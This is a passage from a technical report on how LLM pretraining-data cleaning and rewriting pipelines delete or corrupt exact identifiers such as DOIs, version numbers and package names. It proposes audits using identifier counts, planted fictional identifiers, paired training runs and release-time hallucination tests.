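Replacement commands can still damage identifiers. If a line mentions versions 2.4.1 and 2.4.10, a command to replace "2.4.1" matches both. UltraX filters out ambiguous replacements, and its training examples include enough surrounding text to make each target unique. But the researchers derived those examples by comparing original pages with a larger model's rewrites. If the larger model miscopied a DOI, the small model could learn from a command that makes the same mistake. About 61% of the training examples in the main experiments included a string replacement.

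*DataOrchestra* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines both methods. A model with 1.7 billion weights decides whether to drop each chunk, leave it alone or clean it. Separate models do the cleaning, which can involve deleting whole lines, repairing the text or adding explanations. The system dropped or left alone about 35% of chunks, and identifiers in the chunks it left alone were unchanged.

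### What the instructions do to references

Qin and colleagues prompted a language model to clean text by removing all reference lists, whatever their format, along with ISBNs, version numbers and web addresses. The prompt kept code blocks and in-text citations such as "(Smith, 2020)". Like the rules that cut bibliographies out of arXiv papers, this cleaning can leave a work's name in the text without its identifiers.

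The researchers wrote this prompt for academic books and papers that software had converted from scanned PDFs. Their corpus also includes papers from PubMed Central, arXiv and S2ORC, a collection of research papers. Those papers probably went through the same step, because the paper's statistics list every document as cleaned or as both cleaned and expanded. The researchers did not apply the prompt to the ordinary web pages in their training mix.

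The second part of *Data Darwinism* is *AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation* (Mi, Shan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had language models write the cleaning prompts for eight categories of academic web text. One model listed faults in sample pages, another wrote a prompt to fix them, a third applied it, and a fourth scored the results from 1 to 10. After 30 rounds, the researchers used the highest-scoring prompt for each category.

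Their prompt for high-quality medical pages tells the model to keep full reference entries and delete in-text citations only if they have no matching entry. But it also tells the model to delete personal names, which could conflict with keeping authors' names in references, and to replace inessential brand names with general descriptions, such as "commercial assay". The prompt for lower-quality mathematics pages keeps publication citations but removes raw URLs, which would include a DOI written as a link.

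In DataOrchestra, the instructions for choosing cleaning steps list bibliographies, ISBNs and page counts among the lines to delete.

Consider this invented passage:

> We analysed the samples with ExampleStat 2.4.1 (https://example.org/stat), following Rossi and Chen [1].
>
> References
>
> [1] Rossi, A., and Chen, B. (2021). The theory of sorting. *Journal of Examples*, 12(3), 45–67. https://doi.org/10.5555/abc.2021

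If the models followed their instructions literally, these would be the likely results:

| Part of the passage | Qin and colleagues | Mi and colleagues, medicine | Mi and colleagues, mathematics | DataOrchestra, line deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExampleStat | Kept | Possibly replaced with "statistical software" | Kept | Kept |
| 2.4.1 | Deleted | Possibly deleted with the name | Kept | Kept |
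| Software's web address | Deleted | Probably kept | Deleted | Kept |
| "Rossi and Chen [1]" | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Journal, volume and pages | Deleted | Kept | Kept | Deleted |
| DOI link | Deleted | Kept | Deleted | Deleted |

UltraX could produce any of these results, depending on the commands its model wrote. For example, it could remove only the software's address by replacing the address and its brackets with nothing.

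### Changes in the published examples

Some of the examples that accompany these prompts include changes that would matter for identifiers. In one, Qin and colleagues praise the model for replacing simple dashes in a French abstract with Unicode hyphens. The two characters look almost the same, but an installation command would fail if the hyphen in opencv-python were replaced this way. The prompt protects code blocks, so the risk is mainly to package names in ordinary sentences.

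In another example, the model rewrote a badly scanned mathematics paper. It deleted all four entries in the reference list but kept citation markers such as [DGM] in the text that followed. It replaced an unreadable formula with "process = random evolutionary family of operators", written as if it were an equation. Qin and colleagues call this conservative because the model did not invent mathematical details, but the original contained no such equation. A model that filled gaps in a damaged DOI in the same way would produce a false identifier.

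In an example from Mi and colleagues, the model removed two exact identifiers from the end of a medical page as boilerplate. They were a press service's registration number and the number of a French law, and few people would miss them. A faithful rewriter will also preserve false strings. In a mathematics example, two answers from a web page give different locations for the same maximum, 1/√(2n+1) and 1/√(n+1), and the cleaned text keeps both.

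### What the benchmarks measure

All four pipelines improved average benchmark scores:

| Pipeline | Compared with | Gain in average score | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, cleaning | Unprocessed scientific text | 0.38 points | More than 20 |
| Qin and colleagues, cleaning and added explanations | Unprocessed scientific text | 1.36 points | More than 20 |
| Mi and colleagues | The same web text before cleaning | 3.96 points | 18 |
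| DataOrchestra, 7-billion-weight model | Unprocessed web text | 2.87 points | 11 |
| UltraX, on FineWeb | FineWeb before editing | 1.06 points | 10 |

None of the tests requires a model to give a DOI, a package name or a page range. The UltraX and DataOrchestra averages come entirely from tests with fixed answer options, so those models never had to produce a string from memory. Qin and colleagues also built a test, which consists of multiple-choice questions about the content of scientific books and papers.

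Of the 18 tests that Mi and colleagues used, TriviaQA is the closest to identifier recall because a model has to write the answer itself. Cleaning raised the TriviaQA score only from 25.3 to 26.7, while the MMLU score rose from 27.5 to 46.1. A lower-rated cleaning prompt led to a slightly higher TriviaQA score, 27.0, but an MMLU score of only 32.6.

Mi and colleagues attribute the large gains to better retention of facts. The cleaned text may instead have helped models learn to answer multiple-choice questions. Without cleaning, the model scored close to guessing on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Cleaning raised its CommonsenseQA score from 20.3 to 39.1. The small change on TriviaQA fits this second explanation better, although academic pages may also be a poor source of trivia.

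Training on less faithful rewrites can produce a higher benchmark score. Huang and colleagues compared DataOrchestra with two earlier methods: RePro, which trains a model to rewrite web text faithfully, and ReWire, which encourages a model to expand on the text's main points. ReWire lost information and added factual errors more often than RePro, but a 7-billion-weight model trained on its text scored 31.6 on MMLU, against 30.7 for RePro and 29.7 for unprocessed text.

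### Checking whether a rewrite is faithful

DataOrchestra's developers used a large language model to check rewrites while preparing about 300,000 examples to train the model that directs the cleaning. This verifier compared each chunk before and after every step, and checked rewritten text for lost content, factual errors and leftover noise. The developers instructed it to fail any rewrite that lost exact numbers, names or code. The rewriting model had up to five attempts to pass, and the developers dropped the step if none did.

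A changed page number should fail this check, but a deleted reference list would probably pass the earlier check on line deletion. That check treats ISBNs, publication dates and journal details as noise, and the verifier is instructed to accept a deletion when in doubt.

The verifier is also fallible. Its verdicts agreed with human judgments on just over 83% of a sample. It checked only the training examples, so no verifier checks each chunk when the finished system cleans a full corpus.

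To measure the results at a larger scale, Huang and colleagues sampled 700,000 documents and had a language model look for lost information and new errors. Human reviewers agreed with more than 86% of the judgments they checked. DataOrchestra had much lower failure rates than RePro and ReWire, and ReWire's were the highest. The researchers did not measure failures for identifiers separately. The overall rate could be low even if the rate for DOIs is high, since most chunks of web text contain no DOIs.

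Mi and colleagues used a broader measure, the similarity in meaning between 1,500 documents and their cleaned versions. It averaged 0.958, compared with 0.937 for Wikipedia-style rewrites, 0.882 for text turned into questions and answers, and 0.619 for pairs of unrelated documents. This is good evidence that cleaning preserved most of the content. But as with Niimi's similarity scores, a wrong digit would barely change the result.

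### Why rephrasing can improve recall

The best evidence in favour of rewriting comes from Moonshot AI's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, a large open-weight model unrelated to LLM360's K2. Its developers had a language model restate knowledge-rich text in different styles and from different perspectives, and compared the meaning of each version with the original. They then tested three ways of using the text, starting from an early version of the model. SimpleQA, the test they used, asks short factual questions that each have a single correct answer:

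| Training text | Passes over the text | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rephrased version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten different rephrased versions | 1 | 28.94% |

In all three cases, the model was trained on each passage ten times in some form, so the number of exposures cannot easily explain the gain. Variety seems to explain only part of it. Of the 5.2-point improvement, 3.6 points came from replacing the original with a single rephrased version, and only 1.6 from using ten rephrased versions instead of one. Facts may have been clearer in the rephrased text, or the rewriting model may have added new ones.

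Varied wording can help because a model that sees a fact in only one sentence may learn to complete that sentence without linking the fact to its subject. When the wording varies, the surrounding words become a less reliable cue, and training favours a direct link between subject and fact. *Knowledge Storage and Extraction* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) found that models trained on invented biographies answered questions about them far better if each biography had appeared in several wordings.

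The same should apply to a DOI, as long as every version copies it correctly. Suppose a rewriting model miscopies 2% of DOIs at random. Ten rephrased versions of a page would contain 9.8 correct copies on average, and the errors would usually differ, so the correct string would still be by far the most common. If the page is the DOI's only source and the model rewrites it once, there is a 2% chance that the corpus will contain only a false DOI. Errors that recur, such as a changed hyphen in a package name, would be worse, because repetition would reinforce them.

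Rephrasing cannot restore an identifier that an earlier step has deleted. Ten rephrased versions of an article without its reference list could give a model ten more exposures to the names "Rossi and Chen" but none to the DOI of their paper. The second step in Qin and colleagues' pipeline could have a similar effect because it adds explanations and analogies to papers. The expanded papers average about 20,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 for those that were only cleaned. If the reference lists are already gone, the added text may make a model more familiar with the cited works without supplying their identifiers.

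## Auditing the cleaning pipeline and testing for cause

Much of the evidence that cleaning removes identifiers comes from reading published rules and working out their effects. A developer with access to the text could measure those effects before the main training run. A full audit would count identifiers at each step, plant fictional ones to see which survive, train pairs of models to test whether a step changes recall, and trace errors back to the training text. No known developer has published such an audit, but parts of it exist:

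| Part of the audit | What exists | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Public registries, and search tools for trillions of tokens | Identifier counts before and after each cleaning step |
| Planting | Experiments that add fictional facts to already cleaned text | Fictional identifiers in raw HTML |
| Paired training runs | Models that differ only in their training corpus | Tests of identifier recall and invention on those models |
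| Tracing errors | Search of some open models' full training data | Search of the same text before filtering |

### Counting identifiers at each step

PyPI and npm publish the names of their packages, and Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, links DOIs to titles, authors and journals. A program could look for these strings in the text before and after each cleaning step. It should separately count strings that look like DOIs but match no Crossref record, because removing false DOIs is an improvement. Crossref does not cover every DOI, so unmatched strings need a second check elsewhere.

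The retention ratio compares the loss of identifiers with the loss of text in general:

R = (m_after/m_before) ÷ (t_after/t_before),

where m is the number of identifier mentions and t is the number of tokens. If a step keeps 40% of the tokens but only 10% of the DOI mentions, R is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. A model trained on a fixed number of tokens from the surviving text will then see a quarter as many DOIs as it would in the same amount of unfiltered text. A ratio of 1 means that the step leaves the density of DOIs unchanged. The ratios of successive steps multiply, so if a quality classifier that favours academic pages has a ratio of 2, the two steps together have a ratio of 0.5.

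Extraction needs a different baseline, because much of a page's HTML is markup. An extractor that kept 10% of all tokens but lost half of the DOIs would still have a ratio of 5. For this step, t should cover only the visible text, while m should include identifiers in link addresses.

The ratio does not show how the losses are distributed. A step that deletes 90% of mentions could leave each of 1,000 DOIs with one of its ten mentions, or leave 100 DOIs intact and remove the other 900. The audit should therefore also report how many identifiers disappear and how many keep only one mention.

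### Counting names and identifiers together

String counts alone can be misleading. The name of the Python package `requests` is also a common English word, and thousands of packages have had a version 2.4.1. A DOI is unique, but a model can learn which paper it belongs to only from text that connects the two.

Suppose a paper's title appears 40 times before a cleaning step, its DOI appears 20 times, and the two appear close together 15 times. Afterwards, the title appears 30 times and the DOI ten times, mostly in lists of bare links, and they appear together only once. The DOI count has halved, but the pair count has fallen by 93%. Without the pair count, an audit would miss that the title is still common in the data but almost no text remains from which a model could learn its DOI.

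*LMEnt* (2025), which describes a set of tools for studying how models acquire knowledge, takes a similar approach to general facts. It counts a fact each time its subject and answer appear in the same chunk of training text. It recognises mentions of an entity rather than matching one exact string, and reports that this gives more accurate estimates of how often a fact appears.

Outside researchers can count pairs in some public corpora with the search engine in *Infini-gram* (2024). The engine sorts a corpus's suffixes, as Lee and colleagues' deduplication program does. This groups all occurrences of a string into one block, and the size of the block gives the count. Counting a string in RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. A query can also combine several strings, and a setting added in 2024 limits how many tokens apart they can be.

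The index takes seven bytes per token, or almost 10 terabytes for RedPajama. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced it to 44% of the size of the original text. They stored only every 32nd entry of the sorted list, plus a compressed, rearranged copy of the text from which the program reconstructs the other entries. They indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors, and estimate that all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 machine-days.

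This smaller index searches bytes instead of tokens, which suits identifiers because a tokenizer can split the same DOI differently depending on the characters around it. But a byte search for 2.4.1 also finds 12.4.10, so the audit must check the characters on either side of each match.

### Planting fictional identifiers

A developer who plants a fictional DOI knows every page that contains it and can recognise a damaged copy. Real identifiers are harder to trace because they may also appear on pages outside the sample. If a rewriting model changes one digit of a real DOI, a count shows only that a mention has disappeared.

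Researchers already plant text in training data to study memorisation. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, in matching versions with and without planted text. They randomly assigned each planted passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Some passages were invented biographies containing e-mail addresses and UUIDs, which are long, random-looking codes that closely resemble exact identifiers.

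With 16 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus recovered details with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt gave most of the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the name, which is more like asking for a paper's DOI. The model also memorised e-mail addresses and UUIDs differently from other details in the same biography, so recall of one fact on a page does not reliably predict recall of another.

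Other experiments offer useful designs. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) added 2,048 fictional facts to pretraining text at controlled rates. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was near chance for facts the models had never seen and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. *FictionalQA* (2025) presents invented facts in various styles that resemble real web pages.

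Wei and colleagues inserted their passages into text that had already passed DCLM's filters and deduplication, so their results show what a model learns from the remaining text but not what the cleaning pipeline removes. Inserting passages into raw HTML, before extraction, would extend these methods to the pipeline itself.

For example, a developer could add a fictional package, examplepkg 2.4.1, to 64 existing pages on different websites. Each page would give the name and version number in one of four formats. If the pipeline uses Trafilatura and then C4's rules for lines, the published rules predict these results:

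| Format | Pages planted | After extraction | After the line rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install command on its own line | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Table row | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Address behind a link | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete sentence | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The experiment would test whether real pages follow the predictions and measure the effects of quality classifiers, which depend on the rest of the page and are much harder to predict. To test deduplication, the developer could plant a series of release pages that differ only in their version numbers. Assigning packages and papers to formats at random would prevent an easily learned name from making one format look better than another.

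Planted text need not disrupt training. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments at once while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, changing 1.8% of its 210 billion training tokens. The model scored 55.15% on benchmark questions unrelated to the experiments, and a matching model trained without them scored 55.51%. They also tested a partly trained model and found no sign that one experiment affected another, but they warn that experiments on similar behaviour could interfere with each other. Experiments with fictional packages and fictional papers might therefore need separate training runs.

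If a released model recommended planted package names, attackers could register those names and publish malicious code under them, which is called slopsquatting. Developers should therefore plant names only in test models, or register them first.

### Training models with and without one step

Counts and planted pages can show what a model will be trained on, but not how this affects its answers. Testing the effect requires training two models that differ only in whether the developer applied a particular cleaning step. *Deep Ignorance* compared filtered and unfiltered models in this way, though it tested their knowledge of biology.

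Keeping everything else equal is difficult because a filter changes the amount of text. Suppose that a corpus has 100 billion tokens and a filter keeps 40 billion, with a retention ratio of 0.25 for DOIs. A DOI with ten mentions in the full corpus will on average have these exposures:

| Training budget | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 billion tokens each | 4 | 1 |
| 100 billion tokens each | 10 | 2.5 |
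| One pass over each corpus | 10 | 1 |

In the last case, the unfiltered model also trains for 2.5 times as long, so a difference in recall could come from the extra training. With equal budgets, the ratio of exposures is always four to one. But with 100 billion tokens each, the filtered model trains on its corpus 2.5 times, so repetition becomes another difference between the models.

Wei and colleagues found that models generally memorised a passage less well when the same number of copies appeared among 500 billion training tokens instead of 100 billion. The timing of exposure also had a large effect. A model that saw the planted text only in the first quarter of training had forgotten it by the end, while one that saw it only in the last quarter remembered more than a model that saw it throughout. Paired models should therefore see the identifiers they share at similar points in training.

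Repetition can change which corpus looks better. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained on text derived from Wikipedia. A model with 35 million weights had a lower loss when trained on the text 36 times instead of 24, but for a model with 80 million weights, 24 was better. Someone running a paired test could mistake this effect for the effect of a filter. Running the comparison both with and without repeated documents, at equal budgets, would help separate the two.

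Each version also needs several runs with different random seeds, which set the model's starting weights and the order of its data. If a score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. With three runs of each version, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to about 1.6 points, so a 1-point change would still be weak evidence.

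The developer should then give both sets of models the same post-training and ask them for identifiers with known exposure counts, recording correct answers, false answers and abstentions separately. If the cleaning step matters only because it removes mentions, the filtered and unfiltered models should do equally well on identifiers they have seen equally often, and the filtered models' extra errors should come from identifiers they have seen less often than the unfiltered models have. If the filtered models do worse even at equal exposure, something else must be contributing, such as a loss of varied wording or of text that links the identifier to its name.

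A third version could restore only the deleted identifiers and the names beside them. If recall returned to the unfiltered level, this would be strong evidence that deleting them caused the decline. If recall stayed low, the rest of the deleted text probably mattered too.

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, tried an alternative to paired runs that takes less compute. They trained Llama 2 7B to "unlearn" parts of its training data and then measured what it could no longer do. When they removed Wikipedia's mathematics articles this way, perplexity on mathematics rose from 5.6 to 28.1, but perplexity on physics also nearly doubled. Unlearning could imitate a stricter filter, with side effects like this one, but it cannot show what a model would have learned from text that a filter had already removed.

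### How well small runs predict large ones

Training a full-sized model twice is too expensive for most tests, so developers use small models to choose their data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing each new source in a small run that takes half its data from that source and half from an established mix. Testing the resulting models on package names or DOIs would add little expense, but the results are useful only if they also hold for larger models.

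*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public test of this. The researchers trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora that differed in their sources, deduplication and filters. They used 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with three random seeds for each corpus and size. In about 80% of pairs of corpora, the one that gave better results in models with 150 million weights also did so at 1 billion. Guessing would be right for 50% of pairs. Eight methods that extrapolated from several small sizes did no better with the same amount of computing.

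Small models solved so few programming problems that their accuracy was almost useless for judging which corpus was better. When the researchers instead measured the probability that a model gave to a correct solution, they predicted the better corpus about 80% of the time. An audit could measure the probability of correct DOIs in the same way, since a small model may give the correct string a higher probability long before it can produce it. However, the method did not help with two sets of mathematics problems, so it may not work for identifiers either.

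Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, are more sceptical of the usual procedure of comparing corpora at the same learning rate, which sets how much a model's weights change at each training step. They trained models with 125 million weights on the DCLM corpus and on a more strictly deduplicated version. DCLM gave better results at one learning rate, but a slightly higher rate reversed the result. A given rate may suit one corpus better than the other, and developers normally tune the rate before a full-sized run.

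Their explanation starts with the change in test loss after one training step, which is approximately

−ηa + ½η²b,

where η is the learning rate, a measures how well the training text points the model towards the test text, and b depends on how sharply the loss curves. At very low rates, the first term dominates and the corpus with the larger a does better. At higher rates, the second term can reverse the order.

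Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training small models at a very low learning rate. For 23 corpora, this raised the correlation between the rankings from a small model and those from a tuned billion-weight model to above 0.95. But the rankings are based on loss averaged over all tokens. A small model trained at a thirtieth of the normal rate or less would probably memorise few rare strings, so this method may not suit a test of DOI recall. Testing several ordinary learning rates would be safer, though it would take more compute.

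Average loss is fairly predictable. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a formula to models with 14 million and 30 million weights and used it to predict the loss of models up to 20 times larger. The typical error was about 8%. That is accurate enough to be useful for planning, but an error of that size could hide the effect of a single filter. Mohri and colleagues also found that rankings of filters can reverse with more computing power.

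None of this work tested whether identifier recall in a small model predicts recall in a large one. Wei and colleagues found that their larger models needed fewer copies to memorise a passage. A filter that reduces a DOI from 16 mentions to four might therefore make no difference to a small model that could not recall it in either case, but reduce recall in a large one. Small paired runs should include planted identifiers, repeated often enough for the model to learn some of them.

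Researchers could begin without training new models, because Magnusson and colleagues released their corpora and models. These include models trained on the same web text before and after quality filters that kept the top 10% or 20% of documents. Researchers could ask these models for package names and DOIs and count the same strings in the corpora. This would be a first test of whether filtering removes identifiers and whether their removal leads models to invent them. The models have at most a billion parameters, so a null result would be weak evidence about larger ones.

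### Tracing errors in open models

A released model's errors can also provide evidence if its training data is public. infini-gram's *API Endpoint* lists an index of all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). For each false identifier that the model gives, a researcher could search for the correct one alongside its name, both in this index and in the web text before filtering:

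| Correct pair before filtering | Correct pair in the training data | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Absent | Cleaning removed it |
| Present often | Present rarely | Cleaning may have weakened recall |
| Present often | Present often | The model confused it with something else or failed to produce it |
| Absent | Absent | The original text never contained it |

The researcher should also search the training data for the false string, because the model may have copied it from there. Correct answers should be analyzed in the same way. Finding that filtering removed most mentions of 60% of the DOIs a model gets wrong is little evidence that filtering caused the errors if it did the same to 60% of the DOIs the model gets right. The best comparison is between DOIs that were equally common before filtering but differed in frequency afterwards.

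The main obstacle is the lack of a matching index of unfiltered text. Infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* lists both DCLM-Baseline, which is filtered, and a Common Crawl snapshot from January 2025. The snapshot is newer than the pages DCLM's developers used, so a DOI that appears only in the snapshot may have been published later. Xu and colleagues had also run the snapshot through resiliparse, so it cannot reveal identifiers lost during extraction. A developer who saved the text after each step could avoid both problems.

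*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler tool for the public, which highlights passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the model's full training data. It finds the longest matches, keeps those that are long or contain unusual words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Tracing an average answer of about 450 tokens takes around 4.5 seconds.

OLMoTrace is poorly suited to exact identifiers because its matches cannot continue past a full stop. This rule prevents matches from running across sentences, but it also breaks up DOIs and version numbers. The tool could highlight fragments of a DOI without checking the whole string. Direct searches with infini-gram avoid this problem.

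### When string matching misleads

Finding a string in the training data does not prove that the model learned it there, as Liu and colleagues point out about OLMoTrace. A model can also produce a string that a search of the data does not find.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by removing text and retraining. They trained models on 33.6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu and collected 50-token passages that a model could complete exactly when given the first half. The model with 1.6 billion weights could complete 151,598 such passages. After they deleted every exact copy of these passages and retrained from scratch, the new models could still complete up to 40% of the passages word for word.

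The researchers found a near-copy in the training data, differing by fewer than 20 small edits, for each surviving passage they looked up. When they deleted any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, only about 1% of the completions remained, and these were mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on many damaged copies of a text, each with different tokens replaced at random. Even a model with half a billion weights could reconstruct the original when about half the tokens in each copy were wrong. Bordt and Pawelczyk later reproduced the general effect in pretraining. Their model completed 74.4% of test sequences that it had never seen verbatim.

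Line breaks or stray spaces may damage a DOI differently on several pages. An exact search would then find no copies, and auditors would wrongly conclude that it was absent from the training data. Searches should allow for differences in spacing, capitalisation, hyphen type and URL encoding. Some journals number their DOIs in sequence, so a model might infer a missing one from its neighbours.

Small changes to a longer passage can also hide its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each changed name interrupted the match. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source. An exact search could miss the tutorial where a model learned a false package name if the model had changed the surrounding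 code.

Influence functions avoid exact matching by estimating how much each training document affected a particular answer. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes using them to study where a model's social reasoning comes from. Liu, Blanton and colleagues considered them too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens, but a researcher could apply them to a smaller set of documents already found by a search. The results would still be only estimates, and the method cannot measure the influence of a page that cleaning removed before training.

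## Auditing the finished model before release

Counting identifiers in the training text shows what a model could have learned, but its answers also depend on post-training, prompts and tools, so developers also need to test the finished model. They can take most of the methods for this test from studies of invented package names and citations.

### Choosing the prompts

The test needs both open tasks, such as writing a program, and direct questions, such as what the DOI of a named paper is. Auditors must request citations explicitly, because when Naser raised the same topics without requesting references, none of the 3,030 answers contained one.

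The choice of prompts can determine an audit's result. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, had six models write Python code. No model imported a nonexistent package on 189 ordinary tasks, but about 41% of the answers did on 100 prompts that named obscure or made-up libraries. Those prompts often supplied the false name, so they mainly tested whether a model would accept it.

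A release test should divide its prompts by software registry or academic field, by popularity and by date, and report each group separately. A test that covers three registries, three levels of popularity, and packages from before and after the end of the training data has 18 groups. With 300 prompts per group and five runs of each prompt, it needs 27,000 answers. Churilov estimates that 215,000 model calls would cost about $1,160, so 27,000 would cost about $145 at the same average price.

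Identifiers newer than the training data are useful in an audit because the model cannot have learned them. Without search, it should say it does not know them. Some prompts should also be new and kept private, since models may have trained on public ones.

### Checking the answers

Errors in the checking software can look like errors by the model. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a tool that re-prompts a model when its code contains a suspicious package name. In the first version, 79% of prompts still had a flagged name after the last attempt. In the later version, the figure fell to about 29%, mainly because the researchers stopped the tool from treating ordinary words as package names and improved how it matched import names to packages. The two versions ran on different but overlapping sets of prompts.

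Churilov's procedure for checking package names is a good one to follow. It looks up each name through two services per registry and repeats both lookups at least 12 hours later. A name counts as missing only if all four lookups fail to find it. If a service is down or the two disagree, the result is "unknown". The procedure also compares the package's creation date with the time of the answer, because the model still invented the name if someone registered it only afterward.

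Import names such as cv2 are correct in code but wrong in an installation command, so the test needs to treat them separately. Churilov accepts the import name of a real package unless the model also gives it in an installation command. The test should also cover other ways of listing packages, such as requirements files, which Churilov's software does not read.

A citation test must check whether the work exists and then whether each field is right. Naser's matching score checks only whether the work exists. The title counts for 60% of the score, the authors for 20% and the year for 20%, while DOIs and page numbers are ignored. A citation with the right title and authors but the wrong year can therefore score 80 out of 100, which is enough for a confirmed match. A release test should find the closest real work, compare every field with its record, and check that the DOI leads to that work.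 Blank fields should count as omissions, not errors.

People should also check a sample of the results. Naser had a language model search the web for 75 citations that the software had classified as hallucinated, and the model found that eight were real.

### How refusals change a ranking

A single error rate can mislead, because a model that refuses many requests has fewer chances to make mistakes. The figures below come from Churilov's study, except for the third column, which divides the second by the share of prompts that the model answered:

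| Model | Errors per package mention | Prompts with an error | Answered prompts with an error | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.37% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 3.39% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 3.69% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.71% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.14% | 31.51% |

Of the models compared, GPT-5.4-mini makes the fewest errors per prompt, the third fewest per answered prompt and the most per mention. Its refusals may not reflect caution, because Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting and counted any answer without usable code as a refusal. A release test should record "I don't know" separately from refusals and unusable answers. It should also count how often a model declines to give an identifier that it recalls correctly in other runs.

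An auditor can repeat each prompt to find false strings that a model produces more than once, and compare models to find the ones they share. Churilov measures the overlap between two models by dividing the number of names both invented by the number of distinct names that either invented. The average across pairs was 0.22. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.18, although the same company makes both.

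Agreement between models can help verify a citation, but it does not show that a package exists. When at least three of the ten models Naser tested cited the same work, that work was real 95.6% of the time. In Churilov's tests, all five models invented the same 104 package names.

### How many answers are enough

A small test that finds no errors can't rule out a low error rate. If a model's true error rate is 1%, it has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of giving 300 independent answers without an error. As a rule of thumb, n answers without an error rule out rates above 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers. Hillah and colleagues found no invented packages in 189 ordinary tasks, but by this rule each model's rate could still be as high as 1.6%.

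Comparing two models takes more data. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent mentions needed from each model is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. Telling 4% from 5% takes about 6,700 mentions per model. Many answers name no package, so at the rate Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned packages in Churilov's test, that would take about 8,900 prompts.

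Repeated answers add less information than new ones. If each group of related answers contains m mentions, and ρ measures how alike they are on a scale from 0 to 1, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five runs of each prompt, one mention per run and a ρ of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the test needs about 20,000 mentions. The same invented name can also recur across different prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5's 1,098 false mentions contained only 605 different names.

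Churilov's significance tests treat mentions as independent, which may make small differences look more certain than they are. The gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is less than half a point, with a p-value of 0.012 after correction for multiple comparisons. If repetition doubled the variance of the rates, the p-value would rise to about 0.15, which is not significant. A developer can avoid this by analyzing all answers to related prompts as one unit.

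With 18 groups, a few will look unusually bad by chance. The developer should therefore decide before the test what counts as a failure, and retest any suspicious group with new prompts.

### Separating missing knowledge from guessing

If a model gives a false DOI, it may never have learned the right one, or post-training may have trained it to guess. To investigate, developers can compare the released model with its base version (the model after pretraining) and test with search on and off. Base models follow instructions poorly, so the test should give both versions a reference to complete, such as a title and authors followed by "https://doi.org/". It should sample many completions, because a model may have learned a string but rarely produce it.

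| Base model | Released model, no search | Released model, with search | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never right | Wrong | Right | Missing or very weak knowledge, and a habit of guessing |
| Never right | Abstains | Right | Missing or very weak knowledge, but no guessing |
| Often right | Wrong | Right | Post-training weakened recall or changed how the model answers |
| Never right | Wrong | Wrong | Search failed, or the model ignored the results |
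| Often right | Right | Wrong | The model trusted a bad search result over its memory |

No known study has made this full comparison for exact identifiers. Even a clear gap in knowledge would not show that cleaning caused it, since the identifier may have been rare on the web from the start. Stronger evidence would be a difference between identifiers that are equally old and popular but appear in different formats. Several patterns would point to a particular cleaning step:

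- The model recalls DOIs that web pages print in full but not those that appear only in link addresses. This suggests a loss during extraction.
- It confuses import names with package names more often in Python than in Java. This suggests that a filter removed Python's dependency files but kept Java's.
- It knows only one version number for projects whose release pages are nearly identical. This suggests deduplication.
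- It repeats the same damaged string, such as a DOI with an extra space. This suggests faulty extraction or rewriting.

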